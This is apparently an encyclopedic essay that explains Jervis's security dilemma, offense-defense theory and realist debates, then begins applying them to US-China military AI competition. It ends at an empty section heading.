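# Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma Between Great Powers

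## Jervis's theory of the security dilemma

In international relations, a security dilemma exists when many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A government that buys missiles because it fears attack gives its neighbors a reason to fear it, and they may then buy missiles too. Two states can arm against each other in this way even if neither wants anything that belongs to the other. Since the late 2010s, analysts have argued over whether artificial intelligence makes the problem worse, as armed forces build it into weapons, command systems and computer networks. They worry most about the United States and China.

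In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave the theory the form that most later writers have used. His examples were fleets, tanks, fortresses and nuclear missiles, and the article does not discuss AI. Anyone who applies his theory to AI is therefore making their own claim, which depends on facts that Jervis never had to consider.

### Anarchy and the vicious circle

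The theory starts from anarchy, which in international relations means that no authority above states can make and enforce rules between them. It does not imply disorder. A government that fears invasion has no police to call, as a household that fears burglars does. It has only its own forces and whatever allies will come to its aid, and if it signs a treaty with the state it fears, nobody can compel that state to keep it.

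The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) described groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each worries about attack and gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst. Because no group ever feels entirely safe, a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" sets in. Herz thought this circle was as old as human society and saw the atomic standoff of his day as its most extreme case.

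The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea to Herz's at about the same time. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, count the two as joint pioneers. In their reading, Herz thought fear built a structure of conflict between groups, while Butterfield traced the fear to people's inability to see how their own peaceful motives could look threatening to the other side. Booth and Wheeler reserve "security dilemma" for the predicament of leaders who cannot be sure what another state intends, and use "security paradox" for when both sides act on their fears and end up less safe. They complain that many writers confuse the two.

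Glaser (1997) observes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that Herz identified the concept but did not develop it very far. The circle Herz described should also operate with equal force everywhere, since anarchy is always present. Yet some states arm frantically against each other while others live side by side for generations in relative calm. Jervis asked more bluntly, "why are we not all dead?" His main addition to Herz was to argue that the dilemma varies in strength and that one can identify what makes it stronger or weaker.

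Jervis observes that people can protect themselves without alarming anyone but criminals, by putting bars on their windows, avoiding dark streets or moving to a safer neighborhood, but states rarely have such options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid any coast, interrupt any trade and cut off any colony, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the King that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was indeed a weapon against Britain, but the Germans knew that in any quarrel the British fleet could seize their colonies and cut off their trade.

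Jervis describes two other problems that anarchy causes, which he treats separately from the security dilemma. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a neighboring state that is content today may not be in ten years. States also often try to protect what they hold by controlling land or supplies beyond their borders, which gives them more to protect. Arthur Balfour, the British statesman, complained that every few years he found a new region Britain had to guard to protect the gateways to India, and that those gateways kept moving further from India.

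### The stag and the rabbit

Jervis uses two games to work out when states can cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, which he takes from Rousseau, a group of men can trap a stag and all eat well if every man stays at his post. If one man runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit, which he likes less than stag, and the others get nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates. Each outcome is written as two letters, C for cooperating and D for defecting, with the player's own choice first.

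| Outcome | What happens between states | Rank in Stag Hunt | Rank in Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | Both cooperate and disarm | 1 | 2 |
| DC | One's own side is armed, the other is disarmed | 2 | 1 |
| DD | Both arm, with a high risk of war | 3 | 3 |
| CD | One's own side is disarmed, the other is armed | 4 | 4 |

Every player in the Stag Hunt ranks mutual cooperation (CC) first, but doubt alone can ruin it. A hunter may suspect that another does not understand the plan, cannot resist chasing a rabbit, or distrusts someone else in the group. If he says so aloud, the others become more likely to abandon the hunt, which gives him more reason to abandon it too.

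Jervis only ranks the outcomes, but assigning them illustrative values shows how much doubt is enough to make a state defect. Let CC be worth 4, DC 3, DD 2 and CD 1, and let *p* be the chance that the other side cooperates. On average, cooperating yields 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and defecting yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Cooperating is the better choice only if *p* is greater than one half. A state that puts the chance at 40 percent expects 2.2 from cooperating and 2.4 from defecting, so it will arm even though mutual disarmament is its first choice.

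With the other payoffs unchanged, if being disarmed before an armed neighbor means conquest, so that CD is worth −7, the threshold rises from one half to nine tenths. If a state can instead survive a betrayal with little loss, so that CD is worth 1.5, the threshold falls to one third. In general, the threshold is (DD − CD) / [(DD − CD) + (CC − DC)], so the worse the outcome CD, the more trust cooperation requires.

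This is why Jervis holds that fear of exploitation, the cost of cooperating while the other side defects (CD), drives the security dilemma most strongly. States' ability to survive exploitation is also a large part of his answer to the question of why we are not all dead. States are mostly harder to destroy than people, and he quotes Adam Smith's reply to a friend who thought war would ruin England, "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." A state that can survive a betrayal can wait to see what its rival does and arm late if it must. The two sides in the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb disagreed about the cost of CD. Opponents thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

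A state's vulnerability depends partly on its geography. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and politically stable at home. It could tolerate disturbances on the Continent because it would have time to stop an aggressor who had shown his intentions. Austria had strong powers on its borders and a population that foreign revolutions might stir up, so it would already be in grave danger by the time an aggressor had shown himself. Austria therefore claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' internal affairs, a doctrine Britain rejected. Jervis can explain this disagreement by Austria's greater exposure, without supposing that the Austrians were more warlike than the British.

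However, a state that is safe because it is stronger than all the others can use that safety to bully them. Jervis thinks the best arrangement is one in which a state loses little if it cooperates and the other defects (CD), but loses a lot if both defect (DD). But if the loss from DD is so large that mutual defection becomes the worst outcome for both, the game turns into Chicken. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will not back down, and the side with more to lose from a breakdown is open to blackmail.

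Cooperation is harder in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the top two illustrative payoffs are swapped, so that DC is worth 4 and CC 3, defecting beats cooperating by one point whatever *p* is, and trust cannot help players who meet only once. Jervis argues that if they expect to keep meeting indefinitely, the game can be analyzed much like the Stag Hunt, in that each player would give up the power to cheat if the others did too. Inspections help, as does breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, because neither side then risks much at any one step or gains much by cheating at it.

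### How fear feeds on arms

Leaders have to estimate *p* from what the other side does, and Jervis thinks they make a particular mistake. A status-quo state, meaning one that wants only to keep what it has, knows its own intentions and tends to assume that everyone else knows them too. When a rival objects to its arms, the state concludes that the rival cannot really be afraid and must be objecting because the arms threaten its plans for aggression.

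The 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty contain a clear example of how policymakers can overlook the fear their own defensive measures cause. Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, assured the Senate that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. A senator asked whether that meant only a nation with aggressive plans had reason to fear it. Acheson agreed, and suggested that any country that felt targeted should recall the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. Neither man seems to have considered that a country without aggressive plans might also fear a new military alliance on its borders.

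Leaders who think this way believe that the only cost of more arms is the money. They buy too many, the other side arms in response, and they take this as proof that they were right. The result is a spiral in which each side keeps arming in response to the other, although neither wants more than security.

Glaser points out that this account does not explain why rational leaders would grow more hostile with each round of arming. If a government cannot tell from a rival's weapons whether the rival is peaceful or aggressive, new weapons give it no reason to change its opinion or assume the worst. Glaser credits Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, with a solution. Suppose side B thinks side A may already feel safe. A state that feels safe and wants nothing more has little reason to arm. If A arms anyway, B can rationally conclude that A is a bit more likely to be a greedy state, one that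 wants to expand even when it is secure. When B responds, A can rationally become more suspicious too. In this version, spirals can begin without misperception, though misperception makes them worse.

### The offense-defense balance

Jervis then adds weapons to the argument through two variables. The better known is the offense-defense balance, which is whether it is easier to take territory and destroy forces or to hold territory and protect forces. He splits this balance into two questions.

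Jervis uses two questions to judge whether offense or defense has the advantage. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, given the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow.

Arms races depend on the relative cost of offense and defense. If defense is cheaper, a state can restore its safety by adding less than its rival added. The rival, if it reacts at all, adds less again, and the process dies out. A reaction ratio *r*, the size of each addition relative to the one before it, can illustrate how strong this effect is, though the illustration is again not Jervis's own. If one side adds 10 units of arms, the other responds with 10*r*, the first responds with 10*r*², and so on. For any *r* below 1, the total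 is 10/(1 − *r*).

At *r* = 0.5 the total is 20 units, of which about 13 belong to the side that began. At *r* = 0.9 the total is 100, ten times the initial purchase of 10 units, and is split almost evenly. At *r* = 1 each purchase matches the last and the sum has no limit, and above 1 each round is larger than the one before. Below 1, equal increases in *r* add more to the total as *r* gets closer to 1. Moving *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 5 units, while moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 50. A modest shift in technology toward the attacker might therefore have almost no effect in one setting and a large effect in another.

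Technology only partly determines *r*. Jervis claims that a defensive advantage calms arms races, provided that states have reasonable ideas of how much security they need. A frightened government may spend two dollars for every dollar its rival spends, even where fifty cents would be enough.

Arithmetic of this kind goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who modeled arms races with a pair of equations. In his model, each side's arms grow in proportion to the other's and shrink under the burden of their own expense, with a constant added for grievance. Both sides settle at a stable level if the burden outweighs the reaction; otherwise their arms keep growing. Jervis thought the theory fitted the years before 1914 well. Smith points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that Richardson did not specify what his model referred to, so nobody can test it without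 first supplying an interpretation. The same warning applies to *r*, because the unit of measurement is obvious for battleships but not for many other things.

Whether it is better to strike first or wait shapes how states behave in a crisis. If striking first gives a large advantage, a government that wants peace but thinks war is likely has a reason to start it. Bismarck described preventive war as suicide "from fear of death," but he also said that no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment. If the defender has the advantage, a state that fears attack prepares to defend itself, which several states can do at once without alarming anyone.

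The belief that offense has the advantage also changes how states behave in peacetime. States that expect short wars keep large forces ready and recruit allies in advance, because they will have no time to build weapons or find allies once a war begins. These alliances harden into blocs. If states expect the winner to lose little, more wars look worth fighting. Governments that expect frequent wars become quick to see ambiguous behavior as hostile.

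Jervis argues that the balance between offense and defense depends mostly on geography and technology. Oceans, mountains and buffer zones slow an attacker down. States are under pressure to use weapons early if those weapons are easy to destroy in their bases, and can wait if they are not. He extends the argument to nuclear missiles and submarines, where the threat of retaliation takes the place of defense. He acknowledges that the balance is hard to judge. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, analysts thought that antitank missiles costing $20,000 each had restored the defender's advantage over tanks costing half a million dollars. Closer study of the war cast doubt on that, and Jervis declined to give a verdict, even though the war was over and the destroyed tanks could be counted.

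### Telling a shield from a sword

Jervis's other variable is offense-defense differentiation, meaning whether observers can distinguish defensive weapons and postures from offensive ones. He considers its effect the larger of the two. An advantage for the defense only makes the dilemma less severe, but when states can acquire protection that is useless for aggression, the dilemma nearly disappears, because one state can make itself safer without making another less safe.

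When offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones, and defense is at least as strong as offense, states gain three benefits. First, status-quo states can recognize each other by the weapons they buy, which gives them a basis for cooperation and prevents conflicts based on misunderstanding. Second, states get warning of an attack, because an aggressor must first acquire offensive weapons. This usually takes time and is hard to hide, so other states can keep modest forces until they see it happening. Third, states have an obvious arms control treaty to pursue, which is a ban on the weapons that attackers need.

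Treaties of that kind have been rare. Jervis's fullest example is the naval settlement of 1922 between the United States and Japan. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. These terms left the Japanese fleet too small to beat the Americans far from Japan, and the Americans without protected bases from which to attack Japan. A Japanese diplomat later described his country's aim as a strength "insufficient for attack and adequate for defense."

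Many people have doubted that offensive and defensive weapons can be distinguished. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in the disarmament talks between the wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." Booth and Wheeler take much the same view. A shield can help its owner attack with a sword, and Russian and Chinese planners have seen American missile defenses this way, as cover behind which the United States could strike first. One of Jervis's own examples also weakens the distinction. Antiaircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within their range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses over the battlefield.

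Jervis replies that the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons is useful even if it is imprecise. It is enough to judge whether a weapon is more useful for attack or for defense, and mobility is a fair guide. Fortifications and early warning systems cannot occupy territory. Neither can the broad railroad gauge that Russia adopted, which complicated supply for any army crossing the border in either direction. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. In 1940, Germany needed tanks to get through the French lines even if France had none, whereas France needed them only because Germany had them.

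This is reasonable, but it leaves many cases unclear. Jervis concedes that naval forces and tactical aircraft are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. He also concedes that even a purely status-quo state will want offensive weapons if defense is too expensive, if it has promised to help an ally by attacking the ally's enemy, or if it may need to retake ground lost at the start of a war. Even a peaceful state has trouble looking harmless if it has commitments around the world.

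### Four worlds

Put together, the two variables yield four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | World 1: doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy what aggressors buy, and attack is the best protection. | World 2: a security dilemma exists, but states may be able to meet their security needs together. |
| **Postures differ** | World 3: no security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can act differently from aggressors, and there is warning. | World 4: doubly stable. |

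Europe before the First World War comes closest to world 1, though not exactly, with its arms races and mobilization timetables. Jervis admits that his theory does not easily explain how the powers avoided war in several earlier crises. World 2 fits most of history, because attackers usually have the harder task, but the armies that defend a fortress can also attack. For world 3 he offers only a hypothetical nuclear case, in which both sides rely on missile submarines and have become very good at finding them.

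Jervis's example of world 4, the best world, is Europe as it would have been in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood the weapons they owned. He also uses Europe in nearly the same years as an example of the worst world, because there he is describing what leaders believed rather than what the technology would have allowed.

The example does not fit World 4 quite as well as Jervis suggests. World 4 requires that states can tell offensive postures from defensive ones, but elsewhere in the article he writes that nobody could have done this for European weapons and strategies during most of the period between 1871 and 1914. The case that Europe misjudged the strength of the defense is much stronger than the case that it could have told the two postures apart, so World 2 may be the safer label for the situation it failed to recognize.

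### Felt vulnerability and 1914

The gap between those two boxes matters because, as Jervis insists, leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may have little to do with how vulnerable they are. This feeling combines how much a government will give up for more security with how much of a threat it sees. Between the wars, France was willing to give up more than Britain and saw a greater threat. It kept a larger army and moved quickly against German assertiveness, and in the 1920s this may have provoked hostility that it could have avoided.

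Before 1914, governments wrongly believed that military technology favored the attacker. Bismarck's wars had been quick and decisive, with fairly limited losses, and observers expected later wars to be the same. Governments looked for permanent allies, raised their military budgets sharply in response to each other, and mostly assumed that losses in the next war would also be limited. Once war seemed near, each side thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization and gain an irreversible lead, and each knew that the other thought so too. When war came, trenches and machine guns stopped attacks on all sides. Jervis writes that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches, and nobody would have had a reason to hurry to attack. The navies' behavior supports his point. Everyone understood that mines, submarines and coastal guns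 made an attack on a fleet in harbor hopeless, so the fleets prepared to defend themselves and did not add to the rush to war.

In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) built on Jervis's article and documented this belief. The machine gun, barbed wire, repeating rifles and railroads had all strengthened defenders, as the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown. European soldiers drew the opposite conclusion. Ferdinand Foch, later a Marshal of France, offered a proof that faster guns favored the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everybody fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets than they receive. If everybody fires ten times a minute, the surplus is 10,000. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and the calculation leaves out the protection defenders get from a trench while the attackers cross an open field.

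Some of Van Evera's quotations are exhortations of the kind generals use to raise morale, which makes them slightly weaker evidence. War plans are stronger evidence, and he finds that every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine between 1892 and 1913.

More recent historical work casts doubt on the German part of this story. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, uses newly available evidence to argue that German leaders wanted to dominate the Continent and expected a long and bloody war. He argues that they did not misjudge modern weapons or attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. Snyder and Lieber (2008) continued the debate in *Correspondence*.

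If Lieber is right, Germany was a greedy state in 1914, and the war that did most to inspire the theory was largely not a result of the security dilemma. The most famous example of states stumbling into war through fear of each other would then be a poor one. The logic of Jervis's games and four worlds would still hold, and what French, British and Russian commanders believed about the offensive would still need explaining. But anyone who cites 1914 as a warning about a new technology should know that the example is disputed.

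Jervis also recognized the opposite mistake, which is to treat an aggressive state as a frightened one. British leaders in the 1930s had learned from the First World War that fear and overreaction could cause a catastrophe, so they were ready to believe that Hitler wanted only to correct limited grievances. Their policy would have suited a frightened Germany, and it helped to destroy Europe. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) poses the same choice for American policy toward China and Russia. The standard prescription for a greedy state is deterrence, with stronger forces and a clear show of resolve. An insecure state is harder to deal with, because the same measures may frighten it into the behavior they were meant to prevent. A rival's weapons purchases help show which kind of state it is when offensive and defensive postures differ, but they reveal much less when the two look alike, and a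 government may then have to choose its policy before it knows whether the rival is greedy or insecure.

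## Taliaferro's defensive realism and the realists who reject it

Jervis asked why states that want only to be safe arm against each other, but he left open how strongly anarchy pushes such states to expand. If the push is strong, a frightened government will behave much like a greedy one, and it matters less which kind a rival is. Realists, the scholars who explain world politics mainly through power and the search for security under anarchy, disagree about how strong it is. Offensive realists think anarchy strongly favors expansion, so great powers seek all the power they can get. Defensive realists think anarchy rewards expansion only under certain conditions, so restraint is often the safer policy.

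The American political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro tried to specify those conditions in *Security Seeking under Anarchy* (2000), an article that is not about AI. To the basic realist picture of states under anarchy, he added four assumptions about the security dilemma, structural modifiers, material power and domestic politics. He needed them because anarchy is the same everywhere and cannot explain why one state expands and another does not.

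### Four assumptions

Taliaferro follows Jervis closely in treating the security dilemma as a permanent feature of anarchy that does not always lead to fierce competition. He adds an explanation of conquest, arguing that states often expand because their leaders mistakenly believe that only aggression can make them secure. He concludes that states should generally pursue moderate strategies, since these are the best route to security.

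The security dilemma is worse between some states than others, and Taliaferro attributes much of the difference to structural modifiers such as the offense-defense balance, geographic proximity and access to raw materials. The offense-defense balance comes from Jervis, who also thought that geography did much to determine it. Access to raw materials mattered for Japan in 1941 because it depended on imported oil. When the United States cut off the supply, Japanese leaders had to choose between giving up their war in China and seizing oil fields in Southeast Asia. With its own oil, Japan would have had less to fear from the same American fleet. Modifiers also vary between pairs of states, so two very powerful countries can pose little threat to each other if an ocean lies between them.

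Taliaferro argues that material power, such as wealth, population and armed force, drives foreign policy, but only through leaders' estimates of it. He had defended this view a few months earlier in *Brother, Can You Spare a Paradigm?*, an exchange of letters by Feaver, Hellmann and colleagues, where he called leaders' perceptions a "conduit" between the distribution of power and policy and denied that beliefs have any influence of their own. Jervis had already distinguished how vulnerable leaders feel from how vulnerable they are. Taliaferro's view is stricter, because it implies that a leader's fear should stem from the actual distribution of power. This fits badly with Europe before 1914, when commanders believed that the attacker had the advantage although the defender did, so their beliefs had considerable influence of their own.

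Finally, domestic politics can make a state respond slowly or wastefully to the world around it. Jervis mostly left this out, since his games treat each state as a single player with one set of preferences. Taliaferro accepts that domestic factors affect foreign policy but denies that they are its main cause.

Legro and Moravcsik, in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, had objected to such additions. They thought realists had borrowed so many factors from rival schools, such as beliefs and domestic politics, that any theory could be called "realist." Taliaferro replied that any theory of foreign policy has to specify how its causes lead to policy. He also thought their stripped-down realism would be useless, since any behavior short of unrestrained belligerence would contradict it.

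The dispute over labels matters little here, but it reflects a practical problem, which is that a defensive realist with four variables can explain almost anything after the fact. If a state holds back, the realist can say the modifiers were mild, and if it attacks, that its leaders misjudged them. Peter Feaver, another contributor to the exchange, warned realists against calling a policy unwise merely because it failed. Anyone who applies Taliaferro's scheme to a new technology should therefore say in advance which way the technology shifts the offense-defense balance and which beliefs about it would count as mistakes.

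### From a new weapon to a new policy

In this scheme a new technology can act as a modifier, for example by making it easier or harder to attack. But it changes what a state does only after leaders have formed a view of it and domestic institutions have responded. Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman later described this process in *Neoclassical realism, the state, and foreign policy* as an imperfect "transmission belt" between the international system and policy. They argue that outcomes generally reflect the distribution of power over the long term, but that in the shorter term states rarely choose efficient policies, and nobody could predict those policies from power alone.

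The reaction ratio *r* from the arms race illustration roughly shows how much the belt can distort. Suppose one side buys 10 units of arms, and a new weapon raises the reaction each side needs from 0.5 to 0.6 of the other's purchase. If both sides respond exactly as needed, total purchases rise from 20 units to 25. If both overrate the weapon and react at 0.9, the total is 100. The technology accounts for 5 of the 80 extra units, and misjudgment accounts for the other 75. Van Evera (1998) likewise concluded in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that the offense-defense balance leaders perceive has larger effects than the real one.

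Institutions can weaken the effect of new power or exaggerate the response to a threat. Taliaferro and his coauthors cite Fareed Zakaria's study of the United States after the Civil War. The country's population and economy grew enormously, but the federal government was too weak to extract and mobilize the new wealth, which delayed America's emergence as a great power. They also cite Thomas Christensen's study of the early Cold War. Mao Zedong and the Truman administration each needed public support for policies they considered necessary in the most important regions, and each won it by competing too hard in less important ones. Hostility between China and the United States was an unintended result.

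AI could fit both patterns, although Taliaferro's 2000 article does not make the connection. A country whose companies lead in AI may get little military power from them until its government can put their technology to use. A government that wants money for military AI has a motive to exaggerate its rival's progress. Both effects depend on domestic institutions, and either could occur without any change in the technology or the balance between attack and defense.

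Leaders' attitudes to loss may matter as well. In *Balancing Risks*, Taliaferro (2004) combined defensive realism with prospect theory to explain why great powers intervene in remote regions that pose no direct threat to them. Prospect theory is a psychological theory that people take bigger gambles to avoid a loss than to make a gain. If the theory also holds for technology, a government that thinks it is falling behind will take more risks than one that thinks it is about to pull ahead, even when the gap is the same size.

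### The case that great powers compete regardless

John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, starts from five assumptions. The international system is anarchic, every state has some ability to attack others, and no state can be certain what another intends. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so.

A defensive realist can accept all five and still disagree about what follows. Mearsheimer reasons that a state can never be sure how much power it will need in the future, so it should gain more whenever the sacrifices are acceptable. He thinks a state is safest when it dominates its own region. In The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, he predicts that if China's economy keeps growing, China will try to dominate Asia as the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere. This prediction rests on China's growing power and does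 not require its present leaders to be unusually aggressive.

*The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's work in The National Interest, gives the defensive realists' answer. They agree that anarchy makes states arm when they would rather not, ally with countries they loathe, and perhaps start wars when they prefer peace. But they expect states to stop well short of dominating others if geography, technology or social organization favors the defense. Conquest tends to unite other states against the conqueror. Occupation is expensive where people resist foreign rule, and a victim with nuclear weapons may be able to retaliate. On this view, a state can have enough power, and seeking more may leave it less safe.

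Two recent articles in *International Security*, which also published Taliaferro's, restate the pessimistic case. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, describes great power competition over the past 226 years and finds it endemic to the modern system of industrialized nation-states. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, answers Jervis more directly. He argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. He concludes that structural realism, which attributes states' behavior to their position in an anarchic system, explains the dilemma better than offense-defense theory does.

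Rosato and Taliaferro both think great powers always face the security dilemma, but they disagree about whether it leaves room for restraint. If Rosato is right, great powers will compete in nearly all of Jervis's four worlds, including the one he called doubly stable. Lynn-Jones, in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, calls offense-defense theory a key component of defensive realism, so refuting the theory would also remove much of the reason to think that restraint is sometimes safe.

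The historical evidence is mixed. Van Evera argues that easy conquest makes war much more likely, and that this danger varies a good deal with the offense-defense balance. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, tested Jervis's claim against more than three centuries of war and argued that the frequency of war in broad historical periods runs counter to the theory's predictions. A defender can reply that leaders act on the balance they perceive, which in 1914 was nearly the reverse of the real one. This is fair, but if neither the weapons nor the wars can count against the theory without a separate record of what leaders believed, the theory becomes much harder to test. Mearsheimer has said it is close to circular to claim that wars start when offense has the advantage, and has asked how anyone could recognize such an advantage.

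The naval settlement of 1922 shows that great powers can sometimes agree to limits that leave each of them safer. But Jervis himself found few treaties like it, and Rosato's claim that competition is almost invariable allows for exceptions, so arms control does not settle the debate either.

### What "intensifies" can still mean

If great powers compete whatever their weapons, then AI did not create the rivalry between the United States and China, and taking AI away would not end it. Someone who accepts Rosato's view can still say that AI intensifies the security dilemma, but the claim has to be about how hard the two sides compete, what it costs them, or how likely they are to go to war. One pair of rivals may spend three times as much of its income on arms as another pair and keep its missiles ready to launch at the first warning, so knowing that both pairs compete does little to show which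 is more worrying.

*When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) offers a version of this argument that an offensive realist could accept. Blagden argues that competition may be a general condition of international politics, but it becomes conflict, cold or hot, only when aggression looks like a feasible way to gain something. Technology and geography help determine whether it does, because they affect whether a defender can deter an attack. His three cases are the difficulty of projecting power across water, the armored breakthroughs of blitzkrieg, and new ways of destroying an opponent's nuclear forces. In each, the offense-defense balance affects how likely and how severe conflict is, even if every state wants as much power as it can get.

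Blagden does not think this rescues all of defensive realism. He doubts that states can escape the security dilemma by choosing recognizably defensive weapons, because an aggressor has good reason to hide its aims. In his account, a technology can make great power rivalry more or less dangerous but does not end it.

A shift in advantage toward the attacker does not necessarily leave states worse off. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe analyze a model in which two states choose how much to arm and then decide whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and a small, cheap force is enough to deter it. As the advantage shifts toward offense, their welfare first falls and then rises. War is likely at the offensive end, yet the states are worst off somewhere in the middle. So a technology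 that helps attackers could make war more likely and still leave states better off, once the cost of arms is counted. This is a result about a model, and relying on it in dealings between nuclear powers would be risky. Still, anyone who says AI makes the dilemma "worse" should specify whether they mean bigger arsenals, more war or lower welfare.

### If the rival is greedy

Defensive realists recommend restraint to states whose rivals are mostly afraid, but the advice can be disastrous if a rival is greedy. A greedy state did not arm out of fear, so it does not calm down when others disarm, and each concession makes its next move easier. Finding out which kind of rival it has may also leave the peaceful state worse off. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only in rather special conditions.

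Randall Schweller, another political scientist, took this objection further, arguing that there is no security dilemma when a greedy state exists. Its neighbors are right to be afraid, and the conflict comes from what the aggressor wants rather than from a misunderstanding.

Charles Glaser rejected Schweller's objection in his 1997 defense of Jervis, *The Security Dilemma Revisited*. He used "greedy" for states that want more than security because "expansionist" and "aggressive" can also describe states that expand out of fear. A greedy state may also be afraid, however.

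In Glaser's analysis, a state that wants only security has the preferences of the Stag Hunt when it faces another state of the same kind. When it faces a greedy rival, expansion becomes useful if extra territory would make it safer, and war becomes more attractive if it might weaken the rival. The peaceful state then has the preferences of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and outsiders may find it hard to distinguish from the state it fears. Glaser reports that some game theorists dislike this formulation because they think a player's payoffs should not depend on who the opponent is. He concedes that a more adequate version needs a game with several rounds.

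Suspicion of greed can also cause trouble when neither state is greedy. The illustrative Stag Hunt payoffs show this if a greedy rival always arms and a peaceful one always cooperates. The chance of cooperation, *p*, is then one minus the chance that the rival is greedy. With the original payoffs, a state should cooperate unless it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be greedy. In the version where betrayal means conquest, *p* must be at least nine tenths, so a state should arm if it puts the chance of greed above 10 percent. Two peaceful states that each put the chance at 11 percent would both arm.

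That security dilemma arises from the possibility of greed, even though no state in it is greedy. Schweller's objection is strongest when one side is greedy and the other knows it. A state that does not know whether its rival is greedy still has to choose between provoking a frightened rival and tempting a greedy one. Even good evidence about a rival's present aims would not entirely remove the problem because, as Glaser points out, the rival may become greedier later under new leaders.

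In his letter in the exchange among Feaver and colleagues, Schweller offers a rule of thumb for identifying greedy states in advance. Status-quo powers are usually the winners of the last major war, who set up the international order to suit themselves. Revisionist powers typically lost that war, or have grown stronger since the winners shared out the benefits. China fits both descriptions, because it was on the winning side in 1945 and has become far more powerful since.

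Legro and Moravcsik replied in the same exchange that the rule was unreliable even for Schweller's own cases. Japan and Italy won the First World War but became revisionist, while defeated Germany worked within the new order under the Weimar Republic. Schweller also says that a revisionist state may oppose the existing order for defensive reasons, so his revisionist is not quite the same as Glaser's greedy state. Proof that China wants to change the order in Asia would not by itself show that it would want to expand even if it felt safe.

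Jervis came to doubt that his theory explained the Cold War, its most obvious case. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls an article in which Jervis asked whether the Cold War was a security dilemma. Gavin had to read it three or four times to be sure Jervis had concluded that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. At a workshop in the early 2000s, Gavin asked him what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not, and whether he believed security dilemmas existed. Jervis smiled and asked him questions in return.

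The Cold War had rival alliances, huge arsenals and decades of mutual suspicion, much as one would expect from a spiral. If Jervis's later view is right, two great powers can show all of these signs even when their conflict started for other reasons. So evidence that the United States and China are each buying military AI because the other is would not be enough to show that fear of each other's weapons is the source of their rivalry. But Jervis was judging what caused the Cold War, and a rivalry that begins for other reasons can still become more dangerous as each side reacts to the other's arms.

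## The case that AI makes the security dilemma worse

Armed forces already use AI target recognition software to pick out vehicles or ships in camera and radar images. They also use autonomous vehicles that act on what they detect. Israel's Harop drone, for example, can circle for up to six hours and then dive onto an enemy radar without human direction. Intelligence analysts use AI to work through more images and signals than people could, and command staffs use it to help plan operations. AI can also help attackers write convincing fake emails and help defenders notice unusual activity on computer networks.

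The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wants to use AI in nearly everything it does. Its January 2026 strategy for military AI set up seven projects (Department of War, 2026). One tests new ways of fighting with and against AI, and another develops software agents to support decisions, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. A third gives commercial AI models to three million civilian and military staff, many of whom will presumably use them for office work.

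This breadth makes Jervis's theory harder to apply, because the theory concerns weapons and military postures. In *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare*, the international security scholar James Johnson (2019) describes AI as more like electricity or radio than a weapon. AI makes other things work better, so its effect on the security dilemma may depend on what it improves.

### An early statement

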